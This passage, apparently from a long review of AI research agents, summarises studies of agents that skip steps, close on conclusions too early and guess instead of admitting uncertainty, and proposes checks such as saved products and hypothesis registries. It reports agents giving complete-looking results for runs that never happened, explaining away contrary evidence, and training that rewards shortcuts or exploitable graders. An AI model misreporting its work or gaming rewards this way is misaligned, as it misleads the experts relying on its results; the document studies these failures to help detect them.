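Sometimes the missing step is a convention that specialists take for granted. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, an agent system for cosmology, on 14 tasks. The tasks use CAMB, a standard program for predicting patterns in the faint radiation left over from the early universe. They ran each task ten times in each of three set-ups: a language model alone, the agent without CAMB's documentation, and the agent with it. Each trial's score was the accuracy of its inputs multiplied by the accuracy of its output, or zero if it produced no usable output.

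| Set-up | Trials with usable output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 9% | About 0 |
| Agent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Agent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The model was GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so the scores mean little now. The way the agent failed is more useful. Without the documentation, the agent produced usable output fairly often but rarely got it right. In 47 percent of those trials, the analysis ran cleanly with largely correct inputs and still produced the wrong curve.

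Documentation fixed most of this, but two tasks still failed silently. In one, most trials left out a setting that controls the units, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000, and every trial left out one part of the signal that the task required. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a value for each angular scale, then averaged them into a single number, though the task required the whole curve. The average scores were 0.09 and 0.02. CAMB's documentation didn't specify the units or the final processing for these quantities, so domain context needs to cover what the output should look like as well as how to run the software.

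Rawat and Flek also tested a more elaborate version of the system on four research problems, running each five times. In one, the task was to find the universe's current expansion rate from the brightness of exploding stars. These data can't determine the rate without an independent measure of distance. In all four trials that finished, the agent reported a value anyway, which only reflected the range of 50 to 90 it had allowed at the start. Rawat and Flek count this as a departure from the instructions, but the prompt they print includes a request for the expansion rate. The fair criticism is that the agent never warned that the data couldn't determine it. On another problem, the agent's five estimates of the mass of the dark matter around one galaxy differed by a factor of almost 1,000, and it didn't flag any of them as implausible.

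### A visible product for each step

These cases suggest that for every required step, the agent should save an output that it can produce only by carrying out the step and that an expert can check quickly. If the method treats each fly separately, the output is a table with one row per fly. If a step removes records, it is the number of records before and after. For a physical quantity, it is the value and its unit next to the range that the expert expects. For a statistical model, it is the formula that the code ran next to the formula in the plan. The formula should include the settings, because an agent can choose the right method and still get the details wrong. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on computational biology, has separate categories for using the wrong method and for using the right one with the wrong parameters, reference data or filters.

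The briefing for the readmissions analysis already asks for patient counts before and after every join and exclusion. It could add the following.

> Save one row per ward with its discharges and readmissions. Save ten examples of the planned returns you removed. Report how many patients came back on exactly day 30 and whether you counted them as readmissions. Report the shortest, median and longest stay, in days. Print the illness adjustment formula that the code ran, with every variable, next to the formula in the plan. Use code to generate all of these from the data. Check the finished set against this list, not your own list of completed tasks.

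The table below applies the rule to the failures described above.

| What went wrong | Product | Would it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| One fly stood in for the group | A table with one row per fly | Yes, because rows would be missing or identical |
| Four planned experiments never ran | A list of finished runs next to the original plan | Yes |
| An argument replaced two required runs | The raw log of every run | Yes, but a table of results would look complete |
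| The code dropped 184 eyes | Counts before and after each exclusion | Only if someone questions the number |
| The model included the injection count | The formula from the code next to the plan | Yes |
| The code made too many follow-up intervals | A row count and every interval for one patient | Probably, from the single patient |
| The agent didn't test the Cox model's assumption | The test result | Yes |
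| The units were wrong by a factor of 100,000 | A unit check | Yes, if the expert knows the expected range |
| An average replaced a curve | A value for every angular scale | Yes |
| The data couldn't fix the expansion rate | The estimate next to the range allowed at the start | Yes, to someone who knows what it means when they match |
| The agent gave up on a target | Any of the above | No |

The rule works best when the missing work would leave a visible gap. The expert or the briefing has to supply the list of products. In the "41/41" case, the checker counted against the agent's own schedule. The products also have to come straight from the run. Opus 4.8's table had every row filled in, so someone who read only the table couldn't tell that two of the runs had never happened.

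Counts are a weaker check than they seem, because the expert has to know what number to expect. An expert who sees 5,794 eyes has no reason to object unless they already know that the correct count is 5,978. The agent would help more by reporting how many eyes fall exactly on each cut-off and whether it kept them. A line reading "184 eyes at the cut-off, excluded" would prompt the expert to ask whether those eyes should have been excluded. The 83,088 rows are also hard to question, because the full dataset contains 118,255 clinic visits and the figure doesn't look absurd. Listing one patient's intervals next to that patient's visits would probably make the error visible.

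In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted data from eight neuroscience experiments into a common format. Every run finished and produced files in the right form. The researchers then compared the numbers of sessions, subjects, trials and neurons with those in a human expert's version, and found cases in which an agent had missed part of a dataset or filtered the neurons incorrectly. But they warn that such comparisons can miss subtle errors that matter scientifically, and can reject correct work when several methods are valid, so they also reviewed the processing steps by hand.

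Some errors leave every count unchanged. Passi and Singh describe another task from the fly laboratory, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame. The number of rows is still right, and a plot of the movement can look normal. It would be better for the agent to report the frame number, in both files, of one easily recognised event, such as the first frame in which the fly walks.

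Products also can't show that the source data are true. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed agents' work using a diagram of the steps. In one task, the agent had to pick out new reviews but never compared them with the existing ones. The final output looked fine, but the diagram revealed that the comparison was missing. In another task, a CV contained a fictional location, and the diagram was little help because every step had handled the false information correctly. The paper recommends linking each step to its exact input and output data so that the reviewer can open the source.

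None of these studies tested the whole rule by comparing agents that had to save products with agents that didn't. The closest evidence comes from the eye study, where the agent ran no diagnostic tests until it was asked to, then ran them in 17 of 18 analyses, though it had been able to do so all along. But a saved product only shows what the agent did. It can't make the agent respond to a bad result. GPT-5.6 Sol had complete records of its method's failures and still wrote the paper. An instruction to save the results should therefore also specify which results require the agent to return to an earlier step.

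## Moving from results to a conclusion

An agent that has carried out every step correctly still has to decide what the results mean. In the readmissions analysis, the fall in the average stay is consistent with both early discharge and a change in record-keeping. If a clerk began entering one-day chemotherapy visits as ordinary admissions, the added short stays would lower the average, and many of those visits would count as readmissions.

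To justify a conclusion, the agent has to consider rival explanations, run a test for which they predict different results, and change its conclusion if the result contradicts the explanation it favoured. The tests for the readmissions question might look like this.

| Explanation | What the agent should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients go home too early | Patients with short stays return more often than equally ill patients who stayed longer | Returns rose just as much among patients whose stays did not shorten |
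| The hospital admits sicker people | The rise disappears after adjustment for diagnoses and laboratory results | Equally ill patients returned more often in 2025 than in 2024 |
| A clerk changed how planned visits are recorded | The rise starts when the clerk changed the coding and consists of planned visits | The rise remains after the agent removes every planned visit |

Arithmetic shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose, for simplicity, that either early discharge or the clerk's recording change caused the rise, and that both are equally likely. If shorter stays had a 90 percent chance of appearing under early discharge and an 80 percent chance under the recording change, finding them would raise the probability of early discharge only from 50 to 53 percent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). Now suppose the agent removes every planned visit and the rise remains. If that result had a 90 percent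 chance under early discharge and a 10 percent chance under the recording change, it alone would raise the probability from 50 to 90 percent.

### Reasoning in 25,000 agent runs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looks for this kind of reasoning in agents working in eight scientific domains. Four of the domains mostly require the agent to follow a procedure: simulating materials, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, requires searching through many possible routes. In the other three, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule, the ions in a solution or the wiring of a network of resistors.

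The study covered more than 25,000 runs with three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model worked in two simple scaffolds. One, ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning before each tool call. The agents did well on guided simulation and surface-building tasks, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 percent on the broadest molecule and ion tasks.

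To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues turned a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, commitments and final answers. Every tool output counted as evidence, and the agent's interpretation of it as a judgment. The model then drew arrows between these items, for example from a hypothesis to its test, from evidence to the judgment that used it, or from a hypothesis to its revised version. It had to support each label and arrow with a quotation from the trace.

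The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test is an untested claim, and evidence is ignored if no later step uses it. If no arrow in the trace leads from a hypothesis to a revised one, the agent never updated its beliefs. The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern appeared.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
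|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief update in the whole trace | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after evidence against a hypothesis | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The 68 percent is the share of traces in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence ignored. Longer traces have more chances to include such a lapse, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models and the one that made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignored evidence. The 26 percent is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent had no reason to revise its hypothesis because nothing contradicted it.

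The labelling rules probably inflate the figure for ignored evidence too. A message confirming that the agent has saved a file counts as evidence, even though no later step needs it. This would help explain why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82 percent) than in those with something hidden to discover (60 percent). Untested claims are more worrying, because they appeared in 63 percent of traces in the domains where testing matters most.

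### A contradiction the agent explained away

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. One of them, the proton NMR spectrum, shows the molecule's hydrogen atoms as a row of signals, and the size of each signal gives the number of hydrogens that produce it. The agent suspected an isopropyl ester, which contains two identical CH₃ groups attached to the same carbon. To test this, it simulated its candidate's spectrum.

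The simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46. The measured spectrum had a signal at almost the same position, 1.43, but from only three hydrogens. The agent noticed the difference and wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it argued that simulations are approximations and can contain errors, and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

Approximation can explain the small difference in position but not the number of hydrogens, which follows directly from the structure. The agent also listed a signal split into four lines as key evidence. Four lines indicate three neighbouring hydrogens, but in an isopropyl group that signal would have seven lines, because there are six neighbours. The graph shows the contradiction with an arrow but doesn't show any revision.

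In a second trace, the same model queried a tool for molecules with the right chemical formula and got a list of 20, including the correct one. It then guessed structures and simulated their spectra one by one, and never used the list to narrow its choices.

### Repeated attempts

An agent that reasons like this can still sometimes get the right answer. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore report pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, its pass^5 is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 0.08. A more common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The same agent's pass@5 is about 0.99. Pass@k is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer, but the medical director can't, so she needs an agent with a high pass^k.

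For the molecule and ion tasks, pass^k fell below 0.05 within four to six attempts. Some of this decline is due to the choice of tasks, because the experiment used ones the agents had solved in 20 to 80 percent of earlier attempts. If an agent succeeds half the time, its pass^k drops below 0.05 by the fifth attempt.

The same experiment tested whether a good start helps. The researchers copied steps from an earlier run into the agent's conversation, repeated the tool calls, and let the agent continue from there. When the agents had to predict the properties of materials, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate above its usual level. For molecules, ions and synthesis planning, the agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps, which left them little to work out. Late steps from a failed run cut success on the molecule and ion tasks to 12 percent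 or less, so the agents seldom recovered from bad reasoning already in the conversation.

### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave each AI model separate questions that tested its knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then used the scores to predict its success as an agent. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variation that their statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 percent, and the scaffold for 1.5 percent. In a separate breakdown, the AI model's whole contribution, including its knowledge, was 45.2 percent.

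The study concludes that better scaffolds alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. The 1.5 percent figure is weak support for this because it comes from comparing only two minimal scaffolds. Neither checks the agent's evidence before the agent submits an answer, and the study deliberately left out more elaborate designs.

The evidence has other limits. All three models are now old; the newest dates from 2025. The pattern rates come from a sample of traces (626, according to the appendix) that one of the tested models labeled. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7 percent of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that the model had produced. Evidence counts as ignored, and a claim as untested, when an arrow is missing, but the model had instructions to leave an arrow out when it was unsure.

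The appendix also gives inconsistent figures for how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence. One paragraph gives 4 and 1 percent of traces, while the detailed results give 41 and 21 percent. The higher figures fit the overall rate of 26 percent. Given these problems, the individual traces are better evidence than the exact rates.

### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

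Another way to test whether an agent uses evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this in October with much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark, each with a dataset on individual cells.

Zhang and Li made three altered versions of each dataset. In the first, they changed only the order of the cells and genes and the sample names, so the answer stayed the same. In the second, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in the third, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. For each version, they recalculated a statistic they had chosen in advance, such as a gene's average activity in one type of cell, to confirm that the edit had worked. The agents received the same question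 every time and did not know the data had been edited.

One question was which of four genes identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a sample of human tendon. The answer was PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agents chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs without the gene. Only three of those runs, all by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, included a statement that the data were insufficient to answer the question.

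For the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and the muscle gene PAX7 in every cell. Five of the 16 runs followed the data and answered PAX7, while the other 11 still answered PECAM1.

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude agents were 95 percent accurate with the original data and 83 percent accurate with no data, so much of what looked like analysis could have been recall or elimination. When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the agents said in 35 percent of runs that the data could not settle the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84 percent of those runs. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed the new evidence in 61 percent of runs and kept the old answer in 30 percent.

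Zhang and Li combine these results into a stricter score. An agent gets credit for a correct answer only if it also changes that answer or reports a problem when the evidence disappears, and revises its answer to match when the evidence reverses. This lowers the Claude agents' score from 95 to 41 percent.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The questions had no option for insufficient data, so an agent that had noticed the problem still had to choose an answer. When Zhang and Li added that option, the credit agents received for giving the original answer after the evidence was withdrawn fell by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on intact data. A biologist might also distrust a dataset in which a muscle gene marks blood vessels. But in most of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data looked biologically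 ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, the agents followed them only 67 percent of the time.

The agents could do the analysis. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to guessing, but accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. Prior knowledge therefore seems to have sometimes kept the agents from following the data, though hiding the names also removed other clues about what the genes do.

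Eighteen questions is a small set, and only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions were suitable for this kind of test. Still, the risk for the readmissions analysis is clear. An agent has read many times that early discharge leads to readmissions, and it could give that explanation without relying on the hospital's data at all. (An expert can perturb the data behind a finished conclusion in much the same way.)

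### Premature closure in medical cases

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* looks more closely at when models stop investigating. It tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each with three rounds, from the first appointment to the plan for long-term treatment. The models had to request information one item at a time, then give a diagnosis and recommend treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent overall.

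The models obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last. By then they were making fewer than two requests on average, and several did not read genetic results that were important for choosing a treatment. Models that gathered more information were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69. Better models may do both, so the correlation doesn't prove that more requests would have corrected the diagnoses.

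Early mistakes tended to last. In 323 cases, a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, and in 212 of them (66 percent) the final diagnosis was still wrong or only partly right. The standard also rose over the rounds, since the last one required a precise genetic subtype. About half of the initially correct diagnoses lost marks by the end, mostly for lack of detail. Wrong diagnoses therefore persisted partly because models settled on an answer too early (premature closure) and partly because the test got harder. Some models recovered well, including Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all six of its early mistakes.

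All 32 models were worst at weighing alternative diagnoses, averaging 44 percent, compared with 67 percent for the diagnosis itself. Yet in the 17 models with full reasoning traces, 91 percent of the assessments met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning. Reviewers marked a specific error in only 9 percent, most often stopping the search too soon, premature closure or anchoring on an early impression. A supervisor who reads only the explanation could easily miss the test that the model never requested.

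*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured closure more directly. The researchers split 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them to a model one at a time. After each observation, the model had to wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, and choosing ended the case. Three other models had marked the first point at which the evidence ruled out every alternative, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. An answer before that point counted as premature even if it was correct.

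Some of the nine models were much better than others at waiting before drawing a conclusion, but extended reasoning, or "thinking", made them rush. The table shows four of the seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with and without thinking.

| Model | Premature answers, thinking off | Premature answers, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
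| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

Qwen3-8B did little better than picking one of the ten diagnoses at random. The larger models had the necessary knowledge, since they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86 percent when they waited until the evidence was sufficient. When Feng and colleagues blocked premature answers until the point marked as having enough evidence, accuracy in those cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. This isn't a practical remedy, because nobody marks that point in a real case. Some of the larger and newer models were too cautious, and kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient or never answered.

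Rearranging the observations that came before the marked point also changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. These were open models, several of them small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest agents.

### Premature closure in fault-finding

Engineers who run large online systems face a similar problem. These systems consist of many small programs, called services, that depend on one another. A fault in one service often appears first as errors or delays in another, so an agent that stops at the first abnormal service it finds may blame the wrong one.

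For *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 traces of agents diagnosing such faults. They ran nine agent frameworks on 500 incidents with the same Qwen model, then ran one framework again with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The faults were deliberate, so the researchers knew where each one started. They also mapped each fault's route from the faulty service to the visible symptom, so they could check each agent's investigation as well as its answer.

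In one trace, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but never looked at its metrics, which would have revealed the fault. It then went back to the service showing the symptom, checked it again and named it as the cause. A supervisor who searched the trace for the faulty service would find it and might assume the agent had ruled it out.

Lu and colleagues found that agents made wrong diagnoses because they left out evidence, misread it or reasoned in ways it didn't support. In successful runs, the agents used each result to choose the next query and investigated for a wider range of purposes. In failed runs, they drifted to unrelated services or repeated shallow queries. Even when they named the right service, they often couldn't reconstruct how the fault had spread.

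Other tests of fault-finding agents had similar results. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in a live system, and diagnosis rates ranged from 38 to 73 percent depending on the agent and model. When a problem combined several faults, the agents tended to find only part of the explanation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirmed the connections between services were normal but then didn't check the routing or configuration. An agent could make both mistakes on the readmissions question, since early discharge and a recording change may each explain part of the rise.

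### Recording hypotheses and changes of belief

Handler and colleagues found that safety-oriented prompts reduced premature closure in all five of their models but did not eliminate it. A stronger remedy is to make the agent record its hypotheses and show how each result changed its assessment of them.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a set of tools called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a testable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. After a test, it attaches the result, states whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and gives a new probability with a reason. The registry keeps every entry permanently.

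The software enforces some rules. The agent can change a hypothesis's probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence comes from a calculation or analysis, it must first certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it can't test a hypothesis any further, it must set that hypothesis aside and give a reason. In one run, the agent proposed a hypothesis at 0.35, attached evidence that lowered it to 0.16, and marked it as refuted.

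Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about crystals. The agent had to find out which structure a fixed simulation model preferred for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. On one question, it proposed at 0.50 that an electronic effect explained the pattern, and the tests lowered this to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and moved on to a different explanation. An expert can trace each change to the result that caused it.

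The researchers also compared three runs of this agent with three runs of an agent that planned its work but had no protocol. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. The agent with the protocol usually updated its beliefs after seeing evidence. The difference is partly due to the design, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without writing down a probability.

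The comparison shows that the protocol produced a record that is much easier to trace, but not that it made conclusions more accurate. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that the agent checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but they do not compare its accuracy with the planning agent's.

The agent also judges its own evidence. In the molecule case, it could have attached the simulated spectrum, declined to certify it because simulations are approximate, and left its belief in the isopropyl ester unchanged. The registry would have accepted this, though an expert could at least have found the entry and objected. Another warning sign is that every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses, or it may not have tested the ones it favoured rigorously enough.

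The protocol also depends on a capable model. On average, GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but attached none of the results.

Two other remedies, which check the evidence behind an answer, did improve accuracy. Feng and colleagues built software that makes the model cite evidence for its diagnosis and checks the citations before the model can submit it. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 percentage points across five models. The software also supplies reference notes on how to tell diseases apart, so some of the gain may come from added knowledge. Lu and colleagues added two components to a fault-finding agent, one that ties its claims to evidence and one that verifies its diagnosis. On two new sets of incidents, the share of correct diagnoses rose in every set-up they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.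 Given these results, scaffolds probably matter more than the 1.5 percent figure suggests.

For the readmissions analysis, the expert could ask for a simple version of the record and add a few rules that make it harder for the agent to keep favouring one conclusion.

Before testing any explanation, an analyst should list all the candidates and the result that would count against each one. They should give their favourite the test most likely to overturn it. After each test, they should record the result and how it changed their view. If they set a result aside as unreliable, they should explain why and run another test that does not have the same weakness. They should also consider whether more than one explanation is partly true, and they may conclude that the data cannot settle the question.

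The rule about unreliable results would have required another test before the agent dismissed the missing hydrogens. The last sentence gives the agent the option that Zhang and Li's original questions lacked. Nobody has tested this wording, and an agent could still fill in the record to suit an answer it has already chosen. The expert should therefore pick at least one of the tests, preferably before seeing which explanation the agent favours.

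## Why agents leap ahead and leave steps out

Many of the agents described so far were able to do the work they skipped. The agent in the eye study, for example, nearly always ran diagnostic tests once the researchers asked for them. Researchers have four main explanations for this kind of failure, which can all be true at once: training that rewards only the final answer, grading that favours a guess over "I don't know", the loss of instructions and earlier results during a long run, and weaknesses in the scaffold.

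### Rewards for the final answer

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, a shortcut that happens to reach the right answer gets the same score as careful work.

The shortcut can even earn more if long runs carry a cost, such as a penalty for length. Suppose an agent in training can adjust for illness properly, using diagnoses and laboratory results, or adjust only for age. The full adjustment gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and costs 0.15. The shortcut is right 80 percent of the time and costs 0.02. If a right answer earns one point, the average scores are:

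- Full adjustment: 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75
- Age only: 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78

Training would favour the shortcut, although it is wrong twice as often. A bonus of 0.05 for doing the full adjustment would raise that method's score to 0.80, above the shortcut's 0.78. But if the agent can get the bonus just by writing "adjusted for patient risk", the shortcut would score 0.83 and training would favour it again.

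In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different reward changes behaviour. They started with a small model trained on mathematics and rewarded only for right answers. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfied an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for the number 1 and presented it as the only solution. Mang and colleagues call such a jump a miracle step.

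The model may have memorised some of these answers. When the researchers made it answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83 percent of the problems where it had used miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those where its reasoning was faulty in other ways.

Researchers trained a model with a grader that scored each whole solution against a marking scheme for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71 percent compared with training on answers alone. On one set of competition problems, the share solved with both the right answer and sound reasoning in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent.

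A grader can also score each step separately. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when each solution got a single score, 18.2 percent of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong but earned the same reward as the correct steps. Scoring the steps individually increased the rate of faithful reasoning.

The steps of a data analysis are harder to grade. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* that general-purpose graders missed silent errors. For example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a deforestation map. The zone was missing, but the grader marked the step correct because the code had saved the map without an error. The graders also penalised useful exploration, such as trying a column name and learning from the error message.

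Qiu and colleagues built a grader that can run code to check intermediate results and that treats correctable mistakes differently from fatal ones. Agents trained with it scored higher on two data-analysis benchmarks than agents trained only on final answers. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't prove that the agents skipped fewer steps. Graders of this kind are themselves models, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that they can be biased and that the model in training can learn to exploit them.

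However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found that rewarding only the answer also produced more solutions with correct reasoning, from early in training and on new problems. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where the full adjustment scores higher without the costs, 0.90 to 0.80, because sound work is right more often. Rewarding answers therefore probably does the most harm when a step is laborious and seldom changes the result, or when the model can get the answer another way, such as from memory.

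### Guessing when unsure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward it. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. If an agent is 40 percent sure that early discharge caused a rise in hospital readmissions, giving that answer scores 0.4 on average, while saying that the data are inconclusive scores zero. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, since a guess still scores higher on average than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

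They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the guess about early discharge scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average.

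In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on short factual questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. It reduced errors but also lowered accuracy under ordinary grading, which gives developers who want higher benchmark scores a reason to leave it out. When the question included the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. This is good evidence that grading affects which safeguards look worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that grading caused the guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When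 Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the cause more directly by rewarding "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Critics have questioned the remedy more than the mathematics. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that frequent expressions of uncertainty would harm the user experience. That objection is weaker in expert analysis, because the medical director would surely rather hear that the data can't answer her question than act on a guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that reforming a benchmark changes the training signal only if developers also train on that benchmark.

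*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of small open models. With the confidence threshold at 75 percent, the models declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, they barely took the threshold into account. Larger models may do better, as the four in the other 2026 study did.

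The incentive to guess explains unjustified leaps better than it explains skipped steps. If investigating carries no penalty, an agent optimized for a high score should keep investigating, because more evidence improves its guess. Something else, such as a penalty for long runs, must explain why it stops early.

### Losing instructions and earlier results

An agent can fail on a long task even if it forgets nothing. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and every step matters, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100).

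In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text the agent has to handle, using 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with four links, but its success rate fell to 20 percent with eight and 7 percent with sixteen. GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models are old, so current agents would probably get much further.

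In three other tasks, such as keeping track of account balances, Mittal also varied how much of the conversation the model could see. With the full conversation, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent. With a shortened one, it cut them by about 50 percent. Putting all the operations into a single prompt made no significant difference to the rate of decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and that shortening the conversation makes it worse, because the agent loses its own earlier reasoning. (The study's projections for longer jobs are less reliable. It reports 42 percent success over 8 steps, but its formula and average reliability of 0.61 per step give 2 percent.)

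A faulty scaffold can cause the same loss. Scaffolds often summarise a long conversation to make room for new text. *T1* (2026) describes a training campaign in which the requested summary length didn't fit the space available, and 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary failed. The scaffold then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The problem was easy to miss because the runs still produced results and scores.

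Over a long conversation, an agent may start breaking prohibitions while still following other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models three rules about things to include and five about things to leave out, then tested them over a long software-debugging conversation. In three of the four models with detailed results, compliance with the "do not" rules fell significantly more than compliance with the "do" rules. Compliance with a rule to begin with "STATUS:" stayed near 100 percent at every conversation length. All eight rules concerned formatting, so rules about method may behave differently. But a supervisor who sees the required heading on every message could easily assume that the agent is still avoiding the billing table as instructed.

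### Model or scaffold

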